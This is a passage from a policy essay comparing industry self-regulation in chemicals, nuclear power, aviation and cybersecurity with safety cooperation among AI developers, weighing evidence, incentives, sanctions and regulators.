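King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the facility by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by size. This let them compare large and small companies that made different products.

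Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more for their size and branch of the industry. In the main analysis, they also improved more slowly. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members.

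Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, and improvement sped up after 1990. Members, however, improved no faster than they had before the programme. This may be because Responsible Care drew public attention to companies outside it, giving them more reason to reduce their emissions. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look worse. The study did not measure worker accidents or spills, on which the programme might have had better results.

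Responsible Care could have attracted poor performers because membership gave them some protection from criticism. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies this as one of the main difficulties of self-regulation, along with free riding and members making less effort after they join. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already found collective action problems in Responsible Care.

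The association later replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He also cites a federal report that found his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". This is encouraging, but a new comparison of members' and non-members' emissions would be stronger evidence.

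### What nuclear operators had that chemical companies lacked

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Utilities also have a direct financial interest in their competitors' safety, because federal law makes every reactor operator contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance.

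In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes the American nuclear industry's self-regulation after the Three Mile Island accident as a surprising success. According to a library summary, he drew on well over 100 interviews and found that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) became a powerful force for change. Interviews are a good way to learn why managers changed their behaviour, but they are less useful for working out how much of the fall in risk came from INPO. Every American nuclear operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members.

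King and Lenox think INPO may have worked because its members faced credible sanctions. INPO twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation limited economic competition between utilities, so an operator lost less by helping another.

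*Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* gives the regulator more of the credit, emphasising the NRC's own reforms between 1979 and 1985. But *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the advocacy group Project on Government Oversight, accused the NRC of favouring the industry and found that some high-priority safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. If the group was right, INPO may deserve more credit for whatever improved, or safety may have improved less than INPO's admirers think. Either way, INPO is a poor precedent for purely voluntary cooperation, because it could call in the NRC, which had the power to close a plant.

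### Cybersecurity exchanges and their temporary law

The 2002 survey cited earlier found that few companies reported incidents to the information sharing centres for computer security in their early years. Congress tried to encourage more sharing with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Sharing under the law is voluntary, and companies that share receive legal protections. Besides the antitrust exemption already mentioned, the law gives confidential treatment to business information shared with the government and protects legal privilege, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

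The Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million threat indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). An indicator might be the internet address from which an attack came, which is of little use once the attacker has moved to another one. The total does not show how many were accurate, new to the recipient or still relevant.

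Evidence of results comes mainly from individual cases. Wiley Rein, a law firm, argues that the 2015 law enabled a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked American telecommunications networks. Companies worked with the FBI and other agencies to contain the attackers, and passed information to 80 other countries. This suggests that sharing helps when there is a specific attacker to find, but it does not show how much of the cooperation depended on the law.

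The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress then revived it for short periods, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) explains. The first gap seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Companies may have trusted their existing partners, or expected Congress to restore the law's protection, as it did. A short gap is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the law ended permanently.

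The law now runs until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but that a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, who wants to address free speech concerns, has also held up a long-term renewal, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

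Another temporary funding bill looked inevitable in late November, as CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported. On 5 December a member of the House expected it to last into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. The September funding bill extended the cybersecurity law, and the next one could extend it again.

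AI developers have a direct interest in the outcome. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for AI-related software vulnerabilities, depends on the law's protections. Claims Journal reported in September that the bill by Senators Schiff and Banks to protect sharing among AI companies had been added to an annual defence bill. Companies can probably tolerate a few weeks without legal protection in an exchange they already use, but they are less likely to build a new one if the protection may end within months.

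### Five conditions compared

| | Airlines | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | Cybersecurity exchanges | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | Mostly a shared reputation | Shared accident costs | Shared reputation | Little | Shared reputation, no common fund |
| Sanctions | The FAA can ground an airline | Higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | None for staying silent | None published by the Forum |
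| Regulator | Strong | Strong | Regulates pollution, not the code | Mainly a partner in sharing | Limited and divided |
| Stable technology | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No, attackers adapt | No |
| Competition on safety | Little | Little | Little | Mainly among security firms | Considerable |

Of the four industries, aviation and nuclear power have the best records. Both had strong regulators, credible sanctions and stable technology, and their firms hardly competed on safety. Four cases are too few to tell which of these conditions mattered most, or whether sharing would have worked without one of them.

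### Where AI developers fit

AI developers are most like the chemical companies of the 1980s in that an accident at one could damage public confidence in all of them, but each would pay for its own accidents. Nash observes that trade associations tend to adopt codes when the public thinks an industry is unsafe or cannot control itself. King and Lenox point out that an association that mainly wants to protect its members' reputation can work on public opinion instead of the underlying problem. Outsiders should therefore be wary of counting meetings, principles and signatories as progress.

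A common accident fund would put AI developers in a position closer to that of nuclear power companies. If five developers split the cost of accidents equally, each would pay a fifth of the cost of a competitor's accident and so have reason to want that competitor inspected. But the company at fault would also pay only a fifth, which would weaken its own reason to be careful. To counter this, the fund could charge higher premiums to companies with poor safety grades, but it would need inspectors whose grades the companies trusted.

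On sanctions, the Forum's agreement resembles Responsible Care before it had outside verification. It is voluntary and has no published penalty for a member that contributes nothing, and nobody can enforce the White House Accord in court. But the Forum is closer to INPO in one useful respect, because its six members can watch each other more easily than 180 chemical companies could.

The FAA shows how a regulator can strengthen a voluntary scheme without running it. Airlines choose whether to adopt CAST's remedies, but inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks CAST identified, and may watch it more closely if it has not. American AI developers face the FTC, state laws and a federal task force, but none of these licenses frontier models. A regulator could start by asking each developer how it has responded to the Forum's most serious warnings.

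A government could also require developers to publish comparable figures on safety incidents. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because factories inside and outside the programme had to report their emissions. If all frontier developers had to report incidents in the same way, researchers could check whether members of the Frontier Model Forum were improving faster than other companies.

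The rapid pace of change in AI is a harder obstacle to overcome. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's first analysis team took about a year to report, and many of the projects took several more years. AI developers release new models every few months, so a careful study of one model may describe a system that nobody uses any more. Cybersecurity teams have a similar problem with attackers who change their methods. But an AI developer can often change a filter for all its users within days, while an airline may need years to refit its aircraft. AI developers would therefore need to send urgent warnings as quickly as cybersecurity exchanges do and reserve slower investigations for failures likely to recur in later models.

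AI developers differ most from airlines in how much they compete on safety. Airlines compete on price, routes and service, and rarely claim to be safer than one another. Anthropic uses its safety practices to attract staff and hopes that competitors will copy them. Competing on safety gives a company a reason to invest in it, but also a reason to keep its best methods secret and its failures quiet. Aviation partly avoids this problem by collecting reports from individual pilots, mechanics and controllers. AI engineers could likewise report near misses to a protected hub, which would depend less on each company's willingness to report against its own interest.
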